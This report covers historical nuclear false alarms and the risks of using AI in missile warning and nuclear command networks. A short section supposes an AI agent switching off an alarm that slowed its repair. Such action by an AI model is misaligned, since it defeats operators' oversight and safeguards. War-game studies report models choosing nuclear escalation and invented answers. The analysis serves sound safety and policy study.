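On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon war room showed a huge Soviet missile attack. Engineers had been testing NORAD's new computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated missiles had reached the live displays. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), that was a distortion. NORAD's commander admitted in a letter, now in the Archive, that investigators could not reproduce the exact fault after four months of work. It might have been human error, computer error or both.

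The false attack was convincing because programmers had designed it to look real. Wright writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) that the pattern matched an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president or the secretary of defense aboard. Officers called off the alert because the warning satellites showed no launches. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), NORAD then built a separate test centre for $16 million so that engineers would no longer test software on the live system.

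The next serious alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and more eighteen seconds later, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). SAC ordered its alert crews to start their engines. But when its officers called NORAD, the staff there had no sign of a launch.

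The fault was in a device that formatted NORAD's outgoing messages. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command centres a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what their computers were sending.

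Officers at all the centres recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors showed no launches, and the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between centres. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. Three days later, engineers trying to find the fault reproduced it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

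NORAD stopped using attack warnings as test messages, added a program to compare each outgoing message with the original data, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. GAO later told Congress that a 46-cent chip and lax test procedures had caused the problems.

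Accounts differ on which of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. In the well-known story, an aide phoned him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then phoned back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when the aide phoned again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) dates them to June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm came in the middle of the night and a total of 2,200 looks like the result of a chip writing 2s over zeros.

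Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had entered service that year reported one American missile launch, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow that checked the system's warnings. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) says Petrov decided nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the new satellites and that ground radar showed nothing unusual.

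The probable cause was sunlight reflected into the satellite's infrared sensors. Forden and colleagues guess that it reflected off high clouds over a missile base in Montana. This could happen only near the equinox, when the sun, the base and the satellite lined up. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, so that it could always see the American missile fields from two angles.

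Petrov's reasoning from the number of missiles gave the right answer that night, but it would have led him to dismiss a small real attack. It would also have failed in the 1979 alarm, which showed as many missiles as anyone would expect in a large attack. Checking a different kind of sensor gave the right answer in all three cases.

Investigators disagreed about how dangerous the American alarms were. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the June 1980 errors had not brought the country close to starting a nuclear war, because trained people had to approve every step. GAO wrote in 1981 that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both descriptions fit the facts. The bombers were still several decisions away from an attack, but Soviet officers who saw them preparing might not have known that. The political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out that the same faults could have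 been far more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

### The two-sensor rule

The United States has long required missile warnings to be checked with both heat sensors and radar, because the same natural event is unlikely to fool both. Sunlit clouds can fool a heat sensor, but they give a radar nothing to track. In October 1979 an American radar mistook an old rocket falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile, but the rocket had no hot exhaust for a satellite to detect. Forden and colleagues write that the most important job of the American warning satellites so far has been to assure leaders that missiles have not been launched.

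Requiring two sensors to agree can make false alarms much rarer. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm in one ten-minute window in 10,000. A year has 52,560 such windows, so one sensor gives about five false alarms a year. If the sensors' errors are independent, both give a false alarm in the same window only once in 100 million windows, or about once in 1,900 years.

Now suppose the data from both sensors pass through one computer, which has a one-in-a-million chance in each window of making both appear to show an attack. If p₁ and p₂ are the sensors' chances of a false alarm, and c is the chance that the computer fakes both, the expected number of double false alarms per year is approximately:

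F = 52,560 × (p₁ × p₂ + c)

| Arrangement | Chance of a false alarm per window | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 10,000 | 10 weeks |
| Two independent sensors | 1 in 100 million | 1,900 years |
| Two sensors and a shared computer | About 1 in 990,000 | 19 years |
| Sensors ten times better, same shared computer | About 1 in a million | 19 years |

The computer seems a hundred times more reliable than either sensor, but it causes 99 per cent of the double false alarms, so better sensors would barely reduce their number.

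A shared computer also makes a double alarm much weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose a real attack occurs in one window in ten million, or once in 190 years on average, and both sensors always detect it. When both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real is 91 per cent if they are independent, but 9 per cent if they share the computer.

The American false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 both started in shared equipment downstream of the sensors, which were working correctly. Officers could spot the errors because the satellites and the new radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to all four main command centres. Other sensors, including the older northern radars that watched for intercontinental missiles, sent data only to NORAD. If a fault at NORAD had imitated signals from those older radars, the other centres would have had no direct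 data from the radars to check them against.

Requiring two sensors also makes it easier to miss an attack. If each sensor independently detects 99 per cent of real launches, about 98 per cent will be detected by both, so the share left unconfirmed doubles from 1 to about 2 per cent. Commanders can reduce this conflict between "always" and "never" by taking reversible steps, such as starting bomber engines, when one sensor reports a launch, and waiting for two before doing anything they can't undo.

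### Combining sensor data with AI

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of what is happening. Computers have done this with fixed rules for decades. A machine learning program could look for subtler patterns across the sensors and learn which combinations of readings have turned out to be harmless.

A program that quickly explained most of the harmless signals would let warning officers concentrate on the few that might matter. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers held 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 about natural signals or changes to the sensors, and 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980, they held another 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. Only four events in those eighteen months led to a Threat Assessment Conference.

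Fusion could also reduce the number of missed launches. If four sensors each pick up a faint trace of the same missile and their noise is unrelated, adding their readings makes the signal four times as strong but the noise only twice as strong. The program could therefore detect a fainter missile without causing more false alarms.

AI could also save some time. In Blair's timetable, the warning centres report their confidence four minutes after launch. If AI cut that to two minutes, the president could have nine minutes to think instead of seven. But the earlier estimate would be based on less of the missiles' flight, and a president who waits for radar confirmation would gain little time, because the radars cannot detect the missiles until they rise into view.

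The main danger is that the fusion program becomes the shared computer in the table. Even if each sensor has its own processing, the program can make them less independent, for example by using a satellite alarm to make a radar more sensitive in the suspected direction. Suppose this raises the radar's chance of a false alarm in that window from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Both sensors would then give false alarms together once in a million windows, or every 19 years, even with no fault in the program. Sending each sensor's own report to officers by a separate route, as the United States did with its satellites in 1980, protects against a faulty combined estimate, but it doesn't restore independence if the program has already changed how the radar operates.

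Training the program is also difficult. Satellites have provided plenty of data on what a launch looks like by recording missile tests, space launches and wartime missile attacks, including Iraq's Scud attacks in 1991. But programmers would have to simulate a large nuclear attack, and the program would learn their assumptions about how an enemy would behave. A program trained this way might have classified the 1979 false alarm as a real attack with very high confidence, because its training examples would have come from the same kind of simulation that caused the alarm.

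Engineers also could not wait long enough to confirm that such a program was safe. To be 95 per cent sure that it would report a false attack less than once in a million ten-minute windows, they would need about three million windows without an error, or 57 years. They could test it faster on old recordings, but only against conditions that had already occurred. In 1983 the Soviet satellites were too new for their operators to have learned that sunlight at the equinox could cause a false alarm.

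An enemy may also try to deceive the program by hiding a real attack or faking signs of one. Researchers have repeatedly found that image-recognition programs can change their answers when an image is altered too slightly for a person to notice. Using two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics makes deception harder, because the enemy has to fool both. But if officers see only the program's combined estimate, the enemy may need to fool only the program.

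### Trusting the machine too much

A human check is useful only if people are willing to disagree with the computer. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily.

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges during a simulated flight. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report a problem, these students missed it 41 per cent of the time, while students without the aid missed the same problems 3 per cent of the time. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges showed was wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

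Experience doesn't remove the problem. In another simulator study by Mosier and Skitka's group, professional airline pilots shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning, although other instruments showed no fire.

In a study published in 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues showed 558 people images of possible targets and asked them to identify each as an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave its opinion. The participants knew that it could be wrong, but not that its answers were random. When it disagreed, they changed their minds 58 per cent of the time in one experiment and 67 per cent in another. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

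Knowing more about AI may help people judge how far to trust it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly too reluctant to trust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, but this excess trust levelled off among people who knew the most.

Most of these participants were volunteers with nothing at stake, so the exact percentages would not apply to a warning centre. The officers of 1980, by contrast, questioned the computer within minutes, partly because they dealt with false signals every day. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, had complained in 1979 of a "complacency" about false alerts.

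A good AI program could change those habits. If it dismissed nearly every false signal, officers would get much less practice at finding errors. They would also find the few alarms they saw more believable, with good reason, because the system would be more reliable. But the remaining errors would be those the program had missed, and officers would have to find them with less experience than their predecessors had.

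### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Language models could influence a decision without helping to detect missiles. Staff might ask one to summarise warning reports, predict how an enemy would react or draft a list of options. Researchers have begun to test how the models handle such tasks in imaginary crises.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games, over a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

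At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. A model reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally making a move more extreme than the model had chosen.

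In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not fully explain the difference. Still, testing a model only with unlimited time could give a misleading idea of its advice in a nuclear crisis, when a president may have only minutes.

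The 95 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons to a real president. The rules rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action gained territory and enough territory won the game. The instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable and willing to take risks. No people played the same games, so it is unknown whether people would have been more careful. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few to establish all the findings firmly.

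*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found far less nuclear use. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios, about half of them concerning escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording and put each question to each model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. Threats were more common, and the combined share of answers with a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

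Part of the difference between the studies comes from what they count. Payne's games had about 31 moves on average, counting both sides. If each move had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it at least once. A small tendency in one answer can therefore matter a great deal over a long crisis. The rest probably comes from the game's rules, the presence of an opponent and the different models.

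Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often changed their answers when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Two officers could therefore ask the same model the same question, and it could recommend a nuclear option to one and a non-nuclear option to the other. Asking several times would reveal the disagreement, but consistent advice could still be bad. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

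Taken together, the models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). This gap could be a sensible response to real differences in strategy, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias. A change that comes only from language is harder to defend. Jensen and colleagues cite Touchent, who found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

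These tests leave out much of what a good adviser does. The models had to choose from a fixed list and could not ask for more information, consult allies or propose private talks. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the whole list, the models did so in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. No experts answered the same questions for comparison. Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts in an earlier war game about the United States and China, without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

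Newer models still make up facts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer, and has found high rates for some leading models and low rates for others.

Suppose staff preparing a briefing asked a model 20 questions that it couldn't answer. It would invent about 12 answers if it guessed 60 per cent of the time, and about one if it guessed 5 per cent of the time. Artificial Analysis tests general knowledge, so a model summarising reports that staff had given it might do better. Planners drafting options in peacetime could also check each statement against its source, but during a missile attack staff would have only a few minutes to find the invented answers.

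## AI in routing messages and defending the network

AI could help run the network that carries the president's orders to the crews. Most of the proposed jobs are routine, such as replacing a radio before it fails, moving a signal off a jammed frequency or detecting an intruder. They attract less attention than AI in missile warning because they don't involve assessing an attack. But a routing program may act before anyone has seen its choice, whereas staff can question a bad briefing before anyone acts on it.

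### What officers want and what they have

In *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, General Cotton (2024) said that Strategic Command was developing AI tools to help leaders respond to complex, urgent situations. He also listed obstacles, including incompatible data formats and long waits for permission to run new software. He was mostly interested in planning, and a month later he said he would like to give a president options within a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours.

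Major General Ty Neuman, who directed plans and requirements at Air Force Global Strike Command, said on a panel in March 2025 that AI should find "the fastest and most secure pathway" for a message from the country's leaders to the forces, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). In the Air & Space Forces Association's transcript of the panel, *Next-Generation NC3* (2025), he says planners were also looking at AI for handling cyberattacks and checking connections.

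Davis (2026), who heads Global Strike Command, told the Senate in *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* that by April 2026 the command was already using machine learning to detect and defend against intrusions and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a network with traffic. He did not say which systems this covered.

| Use | What officials have said | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
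| Predicting equipment failure | A Space Force officer suggested it in 2025, and the Air Force wants an AI agent to organise missile records | Planned for missile records |
| Watching link health | Neuman said planners were looking at it | Under study |
| Managing frequencies | Cotton described a spectrum centre opened in 2023, but no AI for this job | Unclear |
| Choosing routes | Neuman described how he would envision it | An idea |
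| Spotting intrusions | Davis said the command was using machine learning | In use or being introduced, extent undisclosed |
| Preparing or checking launch orders | Davis described new planning software without mentioning AI | Unclear |

The present head of Strategic Command, Admiral Richard Correll, has been less specific. *STRATCOM*, by Salem, reports that Correll told the command's 2026 symposium that the Pentagon was modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems, though these may be separate projects.

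Some analysts believe that AI is already more widespread. Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that NC3 uses narrow AI tools for maintenance, monitoring and other support work. But their examples are an Army laboratory's research and a NORAD program that combines data from more than 300 sensors, and neither shows AI running a link that carries launch orders. Hays found in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3, which does not rule out AI in the network around those points.

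### Predicting failures and watching the links

A maintenance program would identify parts to replace by comparing temperatures, power use and repair histories with the records of parts that later failed. Technicians would no longer rely on fixed schedules or wait for a breakdown. The Air Force's current project is more modest. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles* (2026) reports that the service wants an AI agent to combine Minuteman III drawings, maintenance records and other data from about 60 unconnected systems. Earlier attempts at a central system failed. The first phase would cover only unclassified data, and the notice to industry describes no role in launching missiles.

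Failure prediction works best on large fleets of identical machines, but the United States has only four E-4Bs and sixteen E-6Bs. False alarms are another problem. If 250 components each had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given month, a program that caught 80 per cent of the failures and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the healthy parts would flag about 14 components, 12 of them sound. Every unnecessary replacement takes equipment out of service and risks a faulty installation, as happened before the 2010 missile outage in Wyoming. A program that considered each link separately could also send the last two working links for repair in the same week.

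These mistakes usually develop slowly enough for technicians to catch them. If the program is late or switched off, technicians can return to the fixed schedule and accept a few more breakdowns, so maintenance is among the safest places to start using AI.

A program that monitors link health would learn the normal pattern of signal strength, errors and delays on each link, then warn operators when the pattern changed. It would supplement the periodic tests operators do now, and could detect a slowly failing receiver weeks before a test did. But it couldn't determine whether a submarine was receiving a VLF broadcast, because the submarine doesn't reply. If it wrongly reported a link as healthy, operators might not prepare a substitute.

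AI might also help explain why a link had failed. Lieutenant General Gebara told the 2025 panel that an attack on NC3 was easy to attribute in the Cold War, when only one country could have carried it out. Now there are several candidates, and officers may not identify the right one in time. AI could compare the failure with thousands of past faults and find a likely match. But if it mistook an overheated motor for sabotage, it would repeat the error that sent SAC's bomber crews to their aircraft in 1961, and officers might be more likely to believe it because it came from a computer.

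### Changing frequencies under jamming

On HF radio, AI could measure noise, predict which frequencies the upper atmosphere would reflect, and switch frequencies when the current one became unusable. Operators already use frequency forecasts and automatic radios that test a list of channels. A learning program might find a clear channel sooner, especially if jamming kept changing.

A program that changes radio frequencies has to switch the sender and receiver together. If it moves the transmitter to a better frequency while a bomber's radio stays on the old one, it cuts a working link. The receiver could send back its own noise measurements, but a crew trying to stay hidden won't want to transmit. Engineers also have little data on how radio behaves after nuclear explosions in the upper atmosphere, because the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended the tests that would have supplied it. A program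 that performs well against every jammer in an exercise could therefore still perform poorly in a nuclear war.

A fixed timetable of frequencies, stored at both ends, is therefore a good fallback for when the AI program that chooses frequencies is late or off. If eight of ten frequencies are jammed and the timetable spends one minute on each, the crew waits at most eight minutes for a clear one. AI might reduce that wait to seconds, a large gain for a silo crew under attack but a small one for a submarine that can wait for hours.

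### Choosing routes around damage

Neuman argued that a human operator could not work out the safest path when signals were going in many directions and some links might be compromised. Hays suggests that AI could detect jamming or a cyberattack, reroute traffic and recover faster than people could. Both arguments apply more strongly to large volumes of data than to the launch order.

A launch order is so short that the war room can send it over every link at once. In the earlier example of five independent links, each with an even chance of working, the order gets through 96.9 per cent of the time. If a program instead chose a single link, and picked a working one 90 per cent of the time when any worked, the chance would fall to about 87 per cent. Even a perfect program could only match sending the order over all five. An enemy watching a compromised link might learn that a message had gone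 out, but the forces receive emergency action messages routinely, so one more would reveal little.

A damaged network may not have room to send sensor data, video conferences and reports from surviving forces everywhere. Routing software already chooses paths for this kind of traffic by giving each link a score based on delay or load and looking for the path with the lowest total. Mishra and Reiner class pathfinding programs as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same answer. Engineers can therefore check the routing rule, and AI could supply it with better estimates of each link's condition without choosing the path itself.

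A learned router could fail without any visible sign. It might learn to stop sending to stations that had not replied for a long time, because most of them were closed. It could then also stop sending to an airborne command post that was listening without transmitting, which would look the same as a closed station. A router that reached 99 of 100 stations would have a connection rate of 99 per cent, which is green in Strategic Command's grading, even if the missing station was the one due to take over from the Pentagon.

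Numbering the messages and sending tests at fixed times would let each station notice a gap. The station would need to report the gap over a path that the router didn't control, and a submarine might not be able to report it at all. For launch orders, a fixed list of recipients that the program can't shorten is a stronger protection.

Human supervision is harder to arrange than officers' statements suggest. In its 2025 statement to Congress, which Mishra and Reiner quote, Strategic Command promised that a person will stay involved in every step that matters for advising the president on nuclear use or carrying out the president's decision. Choosing the route of a launch order seems to be such a step. Yet Neuman wants AI to choose the route because people can't, and he described the human's role as checking that the transmitted data is right. A person in that role could not judge the AI's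 choice of route.

If the router responds late or is switched off, operators can go back to sending messages on all links. They will do this well only if they still practise it and if the equipment can transmit without waiting for the router.

### Spotting and blocking intruders

An intrusion detector learns a network's normal activity, such as who logs in, at what hour and how much data moves, and flags departures from it. It replaces some of the work of analysts who read network logs and of older programs that recognise only known attacks. It may catch new attacks because it doesn't need earlier examples of them.

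Real intrusions are so rare that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. In a network with a million events a day, one of them hostile, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless events would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each intrusion. NC3 traffic is probably more regular than an office network's, which should make unusual activity easier to detect.

That regularity becomes a danger if the program can block traffic as well as report it. The network has carried practice messages for decades, but never a launch order during a nuclear attack. In an attack, traffic would surge, links would fail and an unfamiliar command post might start giving orders from an aircraft. A detector trained in peacetime could classify all of this as an intrusion and block a genuine order. If the same detector guarded five links and had a 10 per cent chance of blocking the order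 on all of them, they would offer no more protection than three independent links, as in the earlier example of a shared risk.

There is still a case for automatic blocking, because an intrusion can spread in seconds, before an analyst has finished reading the first alert. Hays mentions research by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on programs that would defend networks by themselves. One sensible compromise is to let such a program disconnect office computers and maintenance laptops but never stop a correctly authenticated order, though it could alert staff to anything odd about the order. If the detector is late or off, analysts and older programs still look for intrusions, but more slowly, so some go unnoticed for longer.

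The detector also needs data from equipment that may not produce any. Gebara described a mix of modern nodes with built-in cyber protection, older networked nodes to which engineers are adding it, and some that are hardly computers at all. Connecting all of them to one monitoring system would give AI more complete data, but it would also give an intruder a new path between them. Sending the data out through one-way devices would reduce that risk.

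### Preparing and checking messages

A language model could turn the president's spoken decision into an emergency action message, or check one that an officer had written. This is the least promising of the proposed uses. The war room staff need only a minute or two to prepare the message, so a model would save little time, and a conventional program can fill in a fixed format and reject an impossible date or plan number.

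A small error rate would also matter. If a model got each character right 99.99 per cent of the time, a 150-character order would contain at least one mistake about 1.5 per cent of the time. Error-correcting codes repair damage during transmission, but they would not correct a wrong plan number that the model had entered beforehand. The authentication code would still match, because the order would come from a real command centre.

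AI should not judge whether an order is genuine. Crews check an order by comparing codes, which either match or don't. A program that reported a 98 per cent chance that an order was real would replace this exact test with an estimate and weaken both halves of the always/never requirement. Models could be more useful for sorting the many status reports that arrive after an attack, provided the original reports stayed available. If the model were off, staff would read the reports in order of arrival or by fixed priority codes.

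### The same model everywhere, and the next version of it

If one AI model managed VLF receivers, satellite terminals and the radios aboard an E-6B, a single flaw in it could stop all of those links, even though they use different physics. One model would, however, be cheaper to buy than several, and technicians would have to learn only one. In 2024 Cotton asked for research on cascading effects between AI models, on unexpected behaviour, and on AI entering nuclear decisions indirectly, so Strategic Command has at least recognised the problem.

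Protective software has already caused many computers to fail at once without any attack. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The computers failed together because they all ran the same security software and received the same update.

Updates to a machine learning model are especially hard to review. An engineer can often trace which functions a change to ordinary code affects, but retraining a model may alter millions of parameters at once. A new version can therefore fix twenty mistakes and introduce five in cases the previous version handled correctly. Its average score improves, but one of the new mistakes may stop messages from reaching a command post.

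Test results for one version of an AI router are weak evidence about the next. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a router succeeds at least 99.9 per cent of the time takes 2,995 tests without a failure. If the supplier released a version every month, operators would have to run about 100 tests a day to test each one to this standard. They could update less often, or install the new version on one link at a time and keep the old version on the others until the new one had worked reliably. The second method limits the damage from a bad update, but leaves known flaws on some links for longer.

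### Agents that exceed their instructions

An AI agent could do several of these jobs in sequence, for example finding a fault, changing a setting and restarting the equipment. It might also pursue its task in ways its operators had not approved.

An agent assigned to restore a link might switch off an alarm that was slowing the repair. The agent the Air Force wants for missile records would be much less dangerous with read-only access, because it could still mislead a technician but could not change a setting. Blocking its access to other systems would also protect the network better than telling it not to use them.

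### AI in an attacker's hands

An enemy can use AI to attack nuclear communications even if the defenders use none. The most immediate effect would probably be speed, because a program can search many systems for weaknesses at once without a person directing each step.

Outsiders can't tell how well nuclear command systems would withstand such attacks, because the results of the yearly cyber reviews are secret. Isolation protects the innermost networks from most criminals, but NC3 also uses commercial telephone lines, and some sites draw power from the public grid. An attack on those lines or the grid could weaken NC3 without touching a military computer. Faster attacks also leave engineers less time to fix a newly discovered flaw, and nuclear certification slows them in installing the fix.

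Forged voices are a limited threat to the launch order, because a perfect imitation of the president would still lack the code on the biscuit, and a forged message would lack the codes that the crews check. The people around the president have weaker protection. A false call might delay an adviser, persuade a technician to change a setting, or give a duty officer bad information if it came over an ordinary telephone. Knowing that such forgeries exist could also make staff doubt a genuine call. Calling back on a known secure line would settle most of these doubts, but would take time that the president may not have.

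### Weaknesses in cryptography

Most of these defences rely on encryption and authentication, so an enemy who used AI to find a weakness in the cryptography itself might get past several of them at once.

If someone did find such a weakness, outsiders would not know whether it affected any nuclear system. That would depend on which methods had the weakness, whether NC3 equipment used them, and how much computing power an attack would need. A flaw that takes too much computing power for criminals to exploit could still matter to a military facing a rival state's intelligence service. But the National Security Agency also develops unpublished cryptography for the American military, so a flaw in a common commercial method may not affect launch orders.

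The possible harm from a flaw in a cryptographic method depends on what the method protects. A flaw in encryption could let an enemy read messages. A flaw in the digital signatures that identify genuine software could be worse, because an intruder might pass off a harmful update as the manufacturer's. The secret code on a crew's sealed card is safer because no mathematical discovery can reveal a randomly chosen code. Such a discovery might still expose the systems that generate or distribute the codes.

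Davis told the Senate in April that the Air Force was equipping its missile force with a new VLF receiver that works with new cryptographic standards. To change the cryptography, engineers have to replace or reprogram equipment at both ends of each link, some of it in silos, submarines and aircraft. Until they finish, the network has to support both the old and new methods, because otherwise a crew whose receiver had not yet been updated could not read a genuine order.

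## What governments have promised about AI and nuclear weapons

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of their nuclear weapons as they adopt AI. The promises sound alike but differ in what they cover. If a government has promised only that a person will decide whether to fire, it can keep that promise while AI assesses the warning, chooses a route for the launch order and checks the codes.

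| Promise | What it covers | How far it reaches into communications |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | Sending and checking an order; routine network tasks are unclear |
| Britain, France and the United States, 2022 and 2025 | The same actions, for each country's own decisions | The same |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | Nuclear safeguards, including "validation of communication from command authorities" | Authentication; routing and delays are unclear |
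| Presidents Biden and Xi, 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Not at all |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, 2025 | "Command, control and communications systems" | The whole system, but the resolution isn't binding |

### American policy and law

American officials usually promise a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must take a given decision or action before a system proceeds. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review applied this rule to "informing" and "executing" the president's decisions to start and to end nuclear use. "Informing" includes missile warning and advice, and "executing" includes writing, sending and authenticating the order. The promise therefore also covers the links that would carry an order to stop.

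The word "critical" is open to interpretation. Planners could argue that choosing how to route an order isn't critical as long as a person wrote it. They could say the same of an intrusion detector, even though one that blocked a genuine order would keep crews from carrying out the president's decision. The review also doesn't specify what the person in the loop must be able to do. Its wording covers both an officer with ten seconds to approve a computer's answer and one with the original sensor data and time to disagree.

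In the more specific Section 1638, Congress declared that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" and named three areas of concern: how weapons systems function, how crews validate communications from their commanders, and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. A program that accepted a forged order or rejected a genuine one would clearly violate this policy, but one that delivered a genuine order ten minutes late might not, because the order would still pass the crew's check.

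The section is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a ban. In 2023 Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others proposed a stricter bill, which would have denied federal money for any autonomous weapons system that launched a nuclear weapon, or chose targets for one, without meaningful human control. The bill did not pass in that Congress, and it would not have covered AI that only relayed or checked orders.

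### The British and French pledge

Britain, France and the United States jointly promised "human control and involvement" in the same critical actions in a 2022 paper for the United Nations. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the paper does not mention AI. He adds that the State Department put the 2022 wording into a draft declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but the final version did not mention nuclear weapons.

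The three governments repeated the promise in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a joint statement to a UN committee on 31 October. The promise kept its broad wording even though Donald Trump had succeeded Joe Biden as US president. This time the governments were also responding directly to a proposal about AI, which makes it harder to argue that the promise was never meant to cover AI.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

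On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement is not binding and is much narrower than the pledge by Britain, France and the United States. But it was made between rivals, while those three countries are allies with little reason to fear one another's launch procedures.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put that agreement into a written statement after the talks. Taken literally, Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 statement, including conventional targeting and perhaps the routing of a launch order. But being involved in a decision is weaker than controlling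 it, and without an agreed text, neither side can hold the other to a particular meaning.

### The UN resolution

In autumn 2025 Mexico proposed the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The adopted text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands "human control and oversight" of the whole NC3 system, including any part that uses AI. It also urges the nuclear powers to publish policies stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to report voluntarily on how they carry them out. These policies would cover less than the demand for human control, because a program that only routes messages does not initiate decisions.

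The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six nuclear-armed states: the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

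Britain, France and the United States objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) summarises the other explanations. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan complained that the resolution ignored nuclear risks from AI outside NC3, and differences in how states run these systems and how much they disclose.

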